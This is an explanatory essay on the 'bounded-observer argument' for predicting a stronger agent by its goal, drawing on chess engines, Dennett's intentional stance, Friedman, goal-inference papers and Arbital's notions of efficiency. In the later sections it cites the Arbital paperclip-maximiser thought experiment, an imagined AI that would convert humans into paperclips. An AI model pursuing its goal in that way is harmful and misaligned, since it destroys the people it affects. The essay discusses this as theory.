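# Modelling a stronger agent as a simple utility maximiser: the bounded-observer argument

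## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Someone who has to predict a stronger agent often has no better guide than that agent's goal. The standard example is a club chess player facing a modern chess engine. Stockfish, the best-known engine, is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, its developers say, and on the best hardware it can search more than 500 million positions a second. A club player cannot predict its next move or explain its code. But because the player knows it plays to win, they can expect that a simple trap will fail, that an odd-looking pawn move probably has a purpose, and that they will lose the game.

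Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* goes further. (Arbital is a website of explanatory articles, many by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory.) The article says that an ordinary player should expect to understand the engine's moves only as the ones most likely to win, never in terms such as "it likes to move its pawn". If a move surprises the player, they should conclude that the engine is about to do very well, or that the move they expected was worse than it looked.

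Yudkowsky's writing and the replies to it extend this reasoning from chess to capable agents in general. According to the argument, a bounded observer should treat a strongly optimised agent as an expected-utility maximiser, even if the agent doesn't work that way internally. The bounded observer is whoever models the agent. This observer has limited knowledge, computing power and time, and is weaker than the agent in the relevant domain. A domain is the set of situations and actions within which the two are compared, such as the legal moves in chess. The reasoning has no settled name, and "the bounded-observer argument" is a description of it.

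### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. An agent that does not know which outcome an action will bring can weight each number by its probability and add up the results. With money the arithmetic is familiar: a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility puts utilities in place of the pounds, and the agent's own degrees of belief in place of the coin's known odds. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the source of the coin example, writes the expected utility of an act *a* as

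$$EU(a)=\sum_{s\in S} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

where *S* is the set of ways the world might be, *Cr(s)* is the agent's degree of belief that the world is in state *s*, and *U(s<sub>a</sub>)* is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. An expected-utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose a chess player must choose between two moves and values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0, as tournaments score them. The solid move offers a 10% chance of a win and a 90% chance of a draw, so its expected utility is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The sharp move offers a 60% chance of a win and a 40% chance of a loss, so its expected utility is 0.6, and a maximiser plays it. Now suppose it is the last round and a draw is enough for first prize. A draw is then worth as much as a win, so the solid move's expected utility rises to 1 while the sharp move's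 stays at 0.6, and the maximiser plays the solid move. The position and the odds are the same, so the change in the utility function alone reverses the choice.

It is not obvious that an agent's wants should fit into a single column of numbers. The classical reason for thinking that they might is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from preferences alone. Call any assignment of probabilities to outcomes a lottery, and suppose that an agent's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, the axioms:

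- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it still does so when each comes with the same chance of yielding some third thing, C, instead.

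For any such agent there is a utility function *u* that reproduces all its preferences. In the notation of Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, with Ω as the set of outcomes and *L* and *M* as any two lotteries,

$$L\succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega\in\Omega}L(\omega)\,u(\omega)\;\ge\;\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}M(\omega)\,u(\omega)$$

The agent likes *L* at least as much as *M* exactly when *L* has at least as much expected utility. The function *u* is unique except for its unit and zero point, so replacing it with *au + b*, for any positive *a*, describes the same preferences, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit describes the same temperatures. The 0.6 in the chess example therefore means nothing by itself, and multiplying every score by ten would not change any of the agent's choices.

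An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs fit some single utility function and probability distribution. The theorem gives no reason to think that any particular agent is coherent, since it only tells us what follows if the axioms hold. (The usual case for expecting capable agents to satisfy them turns on money pumps, sequences of trades that leave an agent with inconsistent preferences worse off for certain.)

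### Maximising inside and maximising as if

Bales distinguishes two meanings of "the engine maximises expected utility". The first is that the program contains a utility function and a set of probabilities, calculates each option's expected utility and picks the option with the highest. The second is that the program behaves as if it did this, whatever happens inside it. An as-if model involves only the second claim, which is enough for prediction. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can also establish only the second claim, because it concerns which options an agent prefers, not how it arrives at those preferences. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise treats "maximise expected utility" as a standard for which acts to choose that is neutral about the process behind the choice.

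Calculating expected utility and choosing the act that maximises it do not always go together. People who brush their teeth every morning out of habit calculate nothing, yet the habit may still be the act with the highest expected utility, especially once the effort of deliberating is counted. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), describe a chess program that calculates rationally and finds the correct move, but takes 10<sup>50</sup> times longer than the game allows. Internally, the program is very close to a maximiser, but it loses on time, so an observer who expected it to do whatever wins would predict its behaviour very badly.

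Real engines fall between the two. The mathematician Claude Shannon set out the basic design in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). With a function that showed whether each position was won, drawn or lost, a machine could play perfectly by moving to the best position it could reach. Nobody has such a function for chess, so Shannon proposed a rough score instead: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. The machine searches a few moves ahead, on the assumption that the opponent will pick the replies that lower the score most, and plays the move that leaves the score highest. Stockfish replaces Shannon's formula with a neural network, trained in its latest version on hundreds of billions of positions, and its search is far more refined.

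The program does maximise something, but it is a proxy for winning, and in most games the search stops long before the end. The club player's model leaves out both facts. It is not true that the program "always plays the move most likely to win", but assuming so still gives the player the best forecast available to them.

### Why no physical agent maximises exactly

Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents, which maximise expected utility at every instant, do not exist for non-trivial environments, because computing a choice takes time.

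Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10<sup>120</sup> variations. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. At Stockfish's speed of 500 million positions a second, it would still need more than 10<sup>87</sup> years. *Computational capacity of the universe* gives 10<sup>120</sup> as the maximum number of elementary operations that the universe can have performed in its history.

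Shannon's count is for brute-force search. Modern engines skip nearly all of those variations, and they make mistakes as a result. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 18. A game pair is two games from the same opening with the colours reversed, so two perfect players would always split it. Since each version lost some pairs, both make errors that hurt their results, even though no human can match Stockfish 18. Shannon imagined perfect play as two "mental giants" who sit down, draw for colours and survey the pieces for a moment, after which one of them resigns or they agree a draw.

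And chess is a small world with fixed rules. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a robot with beliefs and desires about just 50 independent propositions. Without further assumptions, its designers would have to store a probability and a utility for each of the 2<sup>50</sup> ways of combining them, more than two quadrillion numbers, and revise them with each new observation. Ignoring the distant future or treating some propositions as unrelated shrinks the table, but such shortcuts generally leave the agent with an approximation. Faster hardware may not make exact calculation feasible either. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) point out in *Uncertainty and computational complexity* that many economic decisions resemble or contain the knapsack problem, the task of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. This problem is NP-hard, and no known method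 is guaranteed to solve every case without the running time growing extremely fast as the cases get larger.

Beliefs raise the same difficulty as choices. A perfectly coherent reasoner would be certain on first seeing the number 82,717 that its factors are 181 and 457, because this follows from arithmetic that everyone accepts. Hardly anyone with ten seconds to think would be certain of it. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which Bales credits to Yudkowsky and dates to 2015, gives a subtler example that could affect even a very advanced agent. The agent first gives a theorem a modest probability. It is then asked about the theorem together with a lemma that would help to prove it. The lemma makes the theorem look more plausible, so the agent gives the pair a higher probability than it gave the theorem alone, although two claims can never be more probable together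 than either is alone. Yudkowsky takes it as settled that perfect coherence takes more resources than any bounded agent has. The bounded-observer argument therefore has to work for agents that are, strictly speaking, incoherent.

### The argument in steps

There are two ways one might try to rescue the maximiser model from this. One is to find a theory of rationality for agents with limited computing power and show that strong agents obey it to the letter. Russell and Subramanian's own proposal, bounded optimality, is a move in this direction: a bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best on the hardware it has. Yudkowsky finds it plausible that some such theory exists, but notes a large gap where its content should be, and prefers to rest any practical conclusions on a second idea. This one concerns only the errors that an observer could predict. In outline:

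1. Some process has strongly optimised the agent in a domain.
2. Strong optimisation would have removed any flaw that a weaker observer could foresee and that costs the agent something.
3. So the observer can foresee no costly flaw in what the agent will do in that domain.
4. So the observer should reason about the agent as if it maximised expected utility there.

"Optimised" covers programmers fixing what goes wrong, automated training that reinforces what works, competition that eliminates losers, and the agent's own attempts to correct itself. The qualifications in step 2 allow for flaws that come to light only afterwards, and for harmless habits that no one had reason to remove.

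Step 1 is empirical. Checking it requires knowing the agent's history, and the answer may be clear for a chess engine but unclear for a government department. Step 2 is also empirical, because it is a claim about what optimisation does in practice, but a conceptual argument supports it. If a flaw is simple enough for the weaker party to work out in advance, the process that built the agent, or the agent itself, should be able to find it. Step 3 follows deductively from the first two. Step 4 is conceptual. It moves from a fact about what the observer can foresee to advice about which model the observer should use, and no experiment on the agent alone could establish it. Yudkowsky marks it as an implicit step in the reasoning and comments, "We don't yet see a relevant case where this would fail", but grants that such a case would open a loophole.

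This argument is easily confused with a bolder one, the main target of Bales's paper, which holds that advanced AI systems will avoid every money pump, so they will satisfy the axioms and behave as if maximising expected utility, regardless of who is observing them. Bales rejects this, partly because satisfying the axioms everywhere may well take more computation than the benefits justify. Bales offers weaker claims instead, including one close to Yudkowsky's: AI systems might be immune only to the forms of exploitation that humans can manage, and so behave like maximisers in most of their dealings with humans.

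The conclusion of the bounded-observer argument is about an agent relative to a particular observer and domain, whereas the bolder argument's conclusion is about a property of the agent alone. This is why Arbital's definition of instrumental efficiency (roughly, the agent's strategy serves its goal at least as well as any the observer can think of) includes the words "relative to you". The advice to treat a chess engine as faultless is for ordinary players, and Arbital exempts an International Grandmaster with hours to think about the game. Someone watching Stockfish 18 with the help of Stockfish 19 has still less reason to follow that advice. A club player who assumes that every move is sound and a stronger observer who spots a losing move can both be modelling the same engine correctly for their own purposes.

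The domain matters just as much. According to the release notes for Stockfish 19, the program prints an error message and shuts down if it receives an invalid board position. Any club player who has read the notes can predict this behaviour exactly, and the assumption that Stockfish plays to win doesn't help them do so.

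## Why an observer describes a system by its goals

A club player can predict Stockfish's behaviour by reading its release notes or by assuming that it plays to win. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess-playing computer to distinguish three ways of predicting a system, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, the observer predicts the machine's behaviour from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, someone could trace the effects of a typed move through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. Dennett calls this a "pointless and herculean labor" and notes that people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

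From the design stance, the observer ignores the physics and assumes that every part works as designed. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Likewise, someone with a chess program's code could predict its next move by carrying out the instructions by hand, and would be right unless the machine malfunctioned.

An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever is most reasonable given those beliefs and desires. To predict a chess computer's move, the observer looks for the best move, given the rules and the position.

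Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers had already become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to assume that the machine worked as designed and that the design was optimal. The opponent need not decide whether the computer really has beliefs, since someone who prefers to talk about its "information-store and goal-specifications" will make the same predictions. The choice of stance is practical, so one person can use the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

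Dennett also says that the intentional stance should work when there is reason to think that the system is well designed and the other stances are impractical. His example is a distant planet full of unfamiliar creatures. If natural selection has shaped them, an observer can find out what they need and what threatens them, and predict that they will mostly act accordingly. The bounded-observer argument has the same structure, with optimisation in general in place of natural selection. Dennett's observer also starts by assuming that the system is fully rational, and lowers that estimate wherever its performance reveals a flaw.

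One weakness that Dennett admits is especially serious for a bounded observer. The prediction depends on finding the best move, and the observer may be worse at this than the computer. A club player who could always work out Stockfish's best move would be as strong as Stockfish. The stance still narrows the options. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit, and in a later paper he says the stance can usually rule out ninety percent of them. With Shannon's figure of about 30 legal moves, these estimates leave between three and six. Likewise, an observer cannot predict a stock trader's exact purchases but may be very confident that the trader will not buy shares in utilities today.

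### What an all-knowing observer would miss

If people use the intentional stance only because they cannot predict a system from its physics, goals might seem to reflect the observer's ignorance and nothing in the system itself. Dennett answers a similar objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick in *True Believers*. Suppose Martians were such good physicists that they could predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They would know days ahead what figures would be printed for the closing Dow Jones average, without ever thinking of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. The objection is that, from their point of view, humans might have no beliefs.

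Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing "something perfectly objective". When they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But they miss a real regularity if they don't see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

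He adds a prediction contest. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among many other things, how the car will brake to avoid a collision at a junction five miles away, and the human's success without such calculations looks like magic to it.

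The Martian lacks only a single short description that covers all the ways of ordering the shares. By stipulation it predicts everything correctly, and it could presumably simulate the other ways of placing the order as well.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes the idea of a short description precise. Transmitting a picture made of 900 black or white dots by listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists mainly of alternating black and white bars, the sender can instead describe the bars and list the dots that don't fit. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern can therefore exist even if an observer lacks the ability to find it.

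Dennett applies this to a chess computer using John Conway's Game of Life. Life is a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three "on" neighbours turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly, so a human observer of Life is in the position of the Martian. The cells can be arranged into a working computer, which could play chess. To predict its next move from the rule, someone would have to update a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. They could instead take the intentional stance and ask what White's best move is. This will sometimes give the wrong answer, because the chess program may not be perfectly rational, but it is the only method a person could carry out in their head.

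Whether a simple model saves enough work to justify its errors depends on the user. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern that often fails, while Brown uses a more complicated one that fails less often but takes much more work to apply. As long as each allows for his error rate when choosing odds, both get rich, and Jones may do better by placing more bets. A bounded observer with a simple model of a complicated agent is in Jones's position.

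### Friedman's billiard player

The economist Milton Friedman defended a similar way of modelling people almost two decades before Dennett's chess computer. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he suggests that we could make excellent predictions of an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player knows the complicated formulas for the best directions of travel. Friedman does not think that players do this mathematics. He is confident in the predictions because players who couldn't reach essentially the same result by some means would not be experts. He makes the same argument about firms, which may act as if they knew their cost and demand functions even if no manager has ever calculated either.

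A critic in Evonomics, an online economics magazine, calls this reasoning circular and says it explains nothing about billiard players. The criticism is partly right, since "experts play well" is close to a definition. But an observer who has separate evidence that a player is an expert, such as a record of won matches, can use the model to predict the player's future shots, though not to explain how the player makes them.

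The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman raises a more damaging objection in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992). Friedman held that a theory's predictions are the only test of it, so the realism of its assumptions does not matter. Hausman compares this to judging a used car only by a road test. Even a buyer who cares only about how the car drives can learn something about how it will drive next year and on other roads by opening the hood. People likewise have to use theories in circumstances where nobody has tested them.

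Suppose someone replaces the cloth on the billiard table with a much slower one. A player who used formulas could adjust by changing one number, while a player who relied on years of practice on fast cloth would leave the first few shots short. The as-if model fitted both players equally well on the old table, and their earlier results would not have shown which of them it would fit on the new one. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*, a series of blog posts, therefore treats an economic model as a set of assumptions together with a scope, the range of cases its predictions are meant to cover. The bounded-observer argument is similarly restricted to a domain, but an observer who cannot look inside the agent may not know where that domain ends.

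### A mechanical observer

Dennett gave no procedure for deciding which stance suits a given system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supply one for an artificial observer that sees only a system's inputs and outputs. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A "device" description specifies directly how the system responds to its inputs, while an "agent" description consists of a goal and the assumption that the system pursues it.

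The observer starts with a large collection of possible devices. Each device *d* is a rule that gives a probability for every possible output, given what has happened so far. The observer also gives each device a weight, *w<sub>d</sub>*, which represents how plausible it seemed beforehand. After watching the system receive inputs *x* and produce outputs *y*, the observer calculates how probable each device made those outputs and takes the weighted average:

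$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_{d} w_d\,d(y\mid x)$$

The observer then does the same with a collection of goals. For each goal *u*, it works out the best action at every step and assumes that an agent with that goal usually takes it, but with some probability ε takes a different action. Since the observer does not know how error-prone the agent is, it averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. This gives a probability π<sub>u</sub> for the observed outputs under each goal, and the weighted average over goals is

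$$M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_{u} w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$$

If the observer began by thinking an agent and a device equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)+M_g(y\mid x)}$$

The system is probably an agent, for this observer, if the goals as a group predicted its behaviour better than the devices did.

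Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. There were four possible goals, each to reach a different balloon. Each device followed a fixed rule that chose a direction based on the last move and the kind of cell in front, and there are about 10<sup>14</sup> such rules. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probability that each mixture gave to the path. Lower is better, and a lead of one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

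| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

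The direct trip to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypothesis by more than 900 to 1. The roundabout trip to the blue one favours it by nearly 100,000 to 1, although the triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed. So a system can be far from optimal and still be easier to predict by its goal than by any of the available mechanical rules. This supports using a goal model for flawed agents, but not the stronger assumption that they make no predictable errors, because the observer allowed for errors throughout.

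The wall-following result is less convincing than the others because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the observer never tested that description. Orseau and colleagues remark that people might be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", and that it seems less like an agent once one knows the simple rule.

### How the observer changes the verdict

In another run, the triangle first seemed to be heading for one balloon and then went to the green one. The device mixture scored 64.5. When the observer assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the agent score was 92.1, and the odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device. When Orseau and colleagues instead allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent score fell to 30.3, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. Only the observer's prior assumptions about agents differed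 between the two cases.

The observer's computing power also matters. Suppose the observer has unlimited computing power and considers every device that a computer program could describe, giving each the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Some of these programs contain a general-purpose planner, which takes any goal and works out how to achieve it. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device consisting of the planner and a goal, which lengthens the description by at most the fixed length of the planner. The agent description's advantage can never exceed this fixed amount, however long the observer watches. The Martian physicists are in much the same position.

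If an observer counts computing time against a description, a device that contains a planner is heavily penalised. Orseau and colleagues consider a "speed prior", which penalises slow programs as well as long ones. They warn that if planning time counts against devices but not against agent descriptions, everything may look like an agent. To correct this, they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily. They also mention the possibility of a prior suited to a particular observer's computing limits and background knowledge, but did not build one.

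The observer in *Agents and Devices* has another advantage over the club player. To score a candidate goal, it first has to solve the grid by finding the best action for every position. This is easy with four balloons, but for the goal of winning at chess the observer would have to work out perfect play. *Agents and Devices* shows how describing a system by its goals can work better than describing its mechanism when the observer can work out what the goal requires. The bounded-observer argument concerns cases in which the observer can't work that out.

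### What the mathematics allows

McGregor, timorl and Virgo study the broader question of which systems an observer could consistently attribute goals and beliefs to. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025) describes their results informally, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) contains the proofs. The observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and looks for an imaginary environment, with a condition for success, in which those responses would give the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The environment represents the system's "beliefs", and the success condition represents its "goals".

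Such an interpretation exists for every system, though it may be trivial. The papers also prove that a behaviour is uniquely optimal in some imaginary environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning it involves no chance. The observer can suppose that a deterministic system believes a single deviation from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances. This is a version of the objection that any behaviour fits some utility function. A behaviour that involves chance is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is optimal, each of these is too, so the mixture is never uniquely optimal. This can change when the comparison covers only agents with limited abilities. Among agents with no memory, for example, a randomised policy is sometimes uniquely optimal.

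A further theorem concerns how the attributed beliefs change over time. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. At the first step it either succeeds and moves to room X, or fails and moves to room Y, and it cannot tell which has happened. To succeed at the next step, it would need to take action A if it is in room X, or action B if it is in room Y. Even if room X is 90% likely, the agent should choose B, because in room X it has already succeeded. It therefore acts as if it were certain that it was in room Y. In general, an observer can keep its interpretation consistent by updating the agent's supposed beliefs on both the evidence and the assumption that the agent has not yet succeeded. The beliefs that best account for an agent's behaviour may thus differ from those that the evidence supports.

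McGregor and colleagues think their results cast doubt on whether agents can be separated from non-agents in the way *Agents and Devices* proposes. The results do show that consistency alone cannot separate them. But Orseau and colleagues gave each description a prior weight and then compared how well the descriptions predict, and an observer can give a contrived belief very little weight. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank interpretations, and suspect that the answer lies in the limits of real agents. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, constrain interpretations more tightly by requiring the system's internal states to behave like beliefs updated by Bayes' rule. An observer would have to know the system's internal workings to check this, so the club player cannot do so.

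### Relative or arbitrary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a reference frame. On the standard account they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a decision that the system itself does not settle. The boundary of a person holding a stick might be at the hand or at the tip of the stick. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be described as having that as its goal. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

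Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. In chess, it is easy to overlook how much of the frame an observer normally has to supply, because the rules settle what counts as a move and as winning. Observers of a company or a government department may disagree about both its boundary and its goal before they make any predictions.

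Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise the proposal that a system pursues a goal to the extent that assuming it does predicts its behaviour. In their example, a mouse runs through a maze towards a piece of cheese. It might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour fits all three goals. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and calculating it exactly soon becomes impractical.

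They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The evidence is limited to two tasks and a few kinds of classifier, and a better method might succeed. An observer could probably also have told many of the networks apart by giving them examples from both tasks and looking at their answers. If so, the experiment is evidence against finding goals in raw weights, but not against inferring them from behaviour.

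Rajcic and Søgaard say that such measurements show only how a system relates to the framework someone uses to model it. Speed is similarly relative. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 km/h relative to the platform. Neither figure is the passenger's "real" speed, but anyone who chose the platform as their frame and got 40 km/h would be wrong. Goal descriptions can work in the same way. Once Orseau's observer has fixed its models and prior weights, the probability that the triangle is an agent follows by calculation. Dennett likewise holds that an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective".

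The comparison with speed fails in one important respect, because observers who describe a system by its goals can disagree about what it will do. Observers on the train and the platform never disagree about what will happen, because they can convert each other's figures exactly. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett rejects the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that rival accounts of a person's beliefs differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit. Dennett imagines two people who each have a good general model of a woman called Ella. One model predicts that she will kill herself and the other that she won't. Both models have been right about equally often, and each person treats their own model's failures as noise.

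Observers can test rival goal models against what happens, because the models can make different predictions. They can't do this with reference frames for measuring speed. The choice between goal models is therefore not arbitrary, since one may keep predicting better than another. But in Ella's case, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which model describes her real beliefs, even after the event. An observer who has to act on one high-stakes prediction therefore has reason to ask whether a different goal would have explained the agent's past behaviour equally well, and what that goal would lead the agent to do next.

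## What it means to have no flaw that a given observer can predict

An observer who has correctly identified the agent's goal must still decide how well the agent pursues it. The bounded-observer argument assumes that the agent is what Arbital calls "efficient", meaning that, relative to that observer and within a given domain, it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance".

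An agent can meet this condition and still make many errors. A club player can know that Stockfish 18 sometimes plays losing moves, because it loses games to Stockfish 19, without being able to identify those moves. An error counts against the agent's efficiency only if the observer can predict where it will occur or in which direction.

### Efficient estimates

An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to an observer, if the observer cannot predict the direction in which the agent's estimates are wrong. Arbital's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence (an AI that outperforms every human at every cognitive task) may not know the exact number, but it would be odd to expect its estimate to be 10% too high. If a human can work out why the estimate would be too high, the AI can presumably follow the same reasoning and correct its estimate.

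Arbital gives the definition only in words, but an inequality makes it more precise. Let *q* be the true quantity, *q̂* the agent's estimate of it, and *E<sub>O</sub>* the set of estimates the observer can produce, including any they get by adjusting the agent's. The agent is epistemically efficient for this observer if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat q-q)^2\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[(e-q)^2\big]\quad\text{for every } e\in E_O$$

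where the averages run over the cases in the domain. A predictable bias breaks the inequality. If the observer knows that the agent's estimates are too high by *b* on average, they can subtract *b* from each one, and the average squared error falls by *b*².

A commenter on Arbital's page turned the reasoning about the star into a short proof. Suppose that an AI corrects every bias it knows about, and that it is better than any human at predicting its own errors. Then no human can predict a bias in its estimates, because the AI would have predicted the bias too and removed it. But the second assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. An AI could also predict its own errors better than humans overall and still miss one that somebody spots. Arbital says that efficiency requires the agent to be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that humans use. If the truth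 sometimes lay among hypotheses that humans can consider and the agent can't, humans would make better predictions in those cases.

The closest familiar example is the price of a heavily traded share. According to the efficient markets hypothesis, such prices already reflect the available information. According to Arbital, this means that anyone who thinks they can reliably predict 10% changes over a month in the share prices of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, is mistaken. Prices can still be badly wrong. If a share has a 60% chance of rising by £2 and a 40% chance of falling by £3, it is certain to move, but the expected change is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so a bet in either direction has no expected profit.

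People who accept the hypothesis use it to judge other people's claims, and they trust the market more than a trader's record. For example, someone who sells options collects small fees in return for covering large losses if prices move sharply. Arbital compares this to "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller" and advises suspecting that a strategy that makes money month after month will one day lose all its gains.

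### Efficient strategies

Instrumental efficiency is the corresponding property for actions. Let *π<sub>A</sub>* be the agent's strategy, *EU<sub>A</sub>* expected utility by the agent's own utility function, and *Π<sub>O</sub>* the set of strategies in the domain that the observer can think of. The agent is instrumentally efficient for this observer if

$$EU_A(\pi_A)\;\ge\;EU_A(\pi)\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi_O$$

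An expected-utility maximiser has to choose a strategy with at least as much expected utility as every available alternative, including those nobody has thought of, while an efficient agent only has to do as well as the strategies the observer can think of. A grandmaster can think of every strategy that a club player can and many more, so an engine that is efficient relative to the grandmaster is also efficient relative to the club player, but the reverse may not be true.

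The formula does not specify whose probabilities to use. If they are the agent's own, a deluded agent could pass the test. A gambler who is certain that red is due expects to win the most by betting on it, though any onlooker could advise them to keep their money. If they are the observer's initial probabilities, the agent would fail whenever it knew something that the observer didn't. The most sensible reading uses the average results that each strategy would actually produce. The observer can only estimate these, and should revise the estimates after seeing what the agent chose.

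Games offer precedents here, but share prices do not, because a market sets prices and does not choose between plans. Arbital notes that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars so that a market designs a thorium reactor at least as good as any design a critic could propose. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. A moderately strong amateur might beat the 1985 engine and notice that it moves its queen more often than it needs to, which would be useful to know when playing against it. An ordinary player without a computer cannot find any such weakness in the 2015 engine.

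Two Arbital pages differ on whether the best chess engines had become efficient relative to humans in general. According to the page that defines efficiency, they had not, because people still take seriously the idea that a human has found a better move when a modern program seems to have made a mistake. *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* rates 2016 computer chess as roughly efficient because teams of humans and computers were starting to lose to computers playing alone, though it includes a request for readers to supply a citation.

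Both could be right, because they apply different tests. A human partner who corrects one real mistake but spoils three good moves weakens the team over a whole game, but is still right about that one mistake. The page on ability levels also allows for an AI whose strength shocks human masters but which has odd weaknesses they can see. Researchers later found this in Go.

### The time machine

Arbital often illustrates efficiency with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. People who imagine it as a mind tend to imagine reasoning with it, and might hope to persuade it that trading with productive humans would yield more paperclips than turning them into paperclips. Arbital suggests picturing a time machine connected to an output channel instead. The machine counts the paperclips that would result from each possible output, then produces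 the output with the highest count. People would ask which future contains the most paperclips rather than try to persuade such a device.

The time machine picture is meant to help people think about the agent's choices, but it greatly exaggerates the agent's abilities. Arbital points out that the time machine could break a 4096-bit encryption key at once, because it would see which key works, whereas a bounded superintelligence would have to find the key somehow.

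The time machine picture is also misleading about risk and information. A machine that sees the actual future never insures against a fire that isn't going to happen, and it never runs an experiment, because it already has the answer. An agent that maximises expected paperclips under uncertainty may do both. An observer can therefore use the time machine to reason about where the agent's actions lead, but not to predict what precautions the agent will take.

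### When the agent's plan looks worse than the observer's

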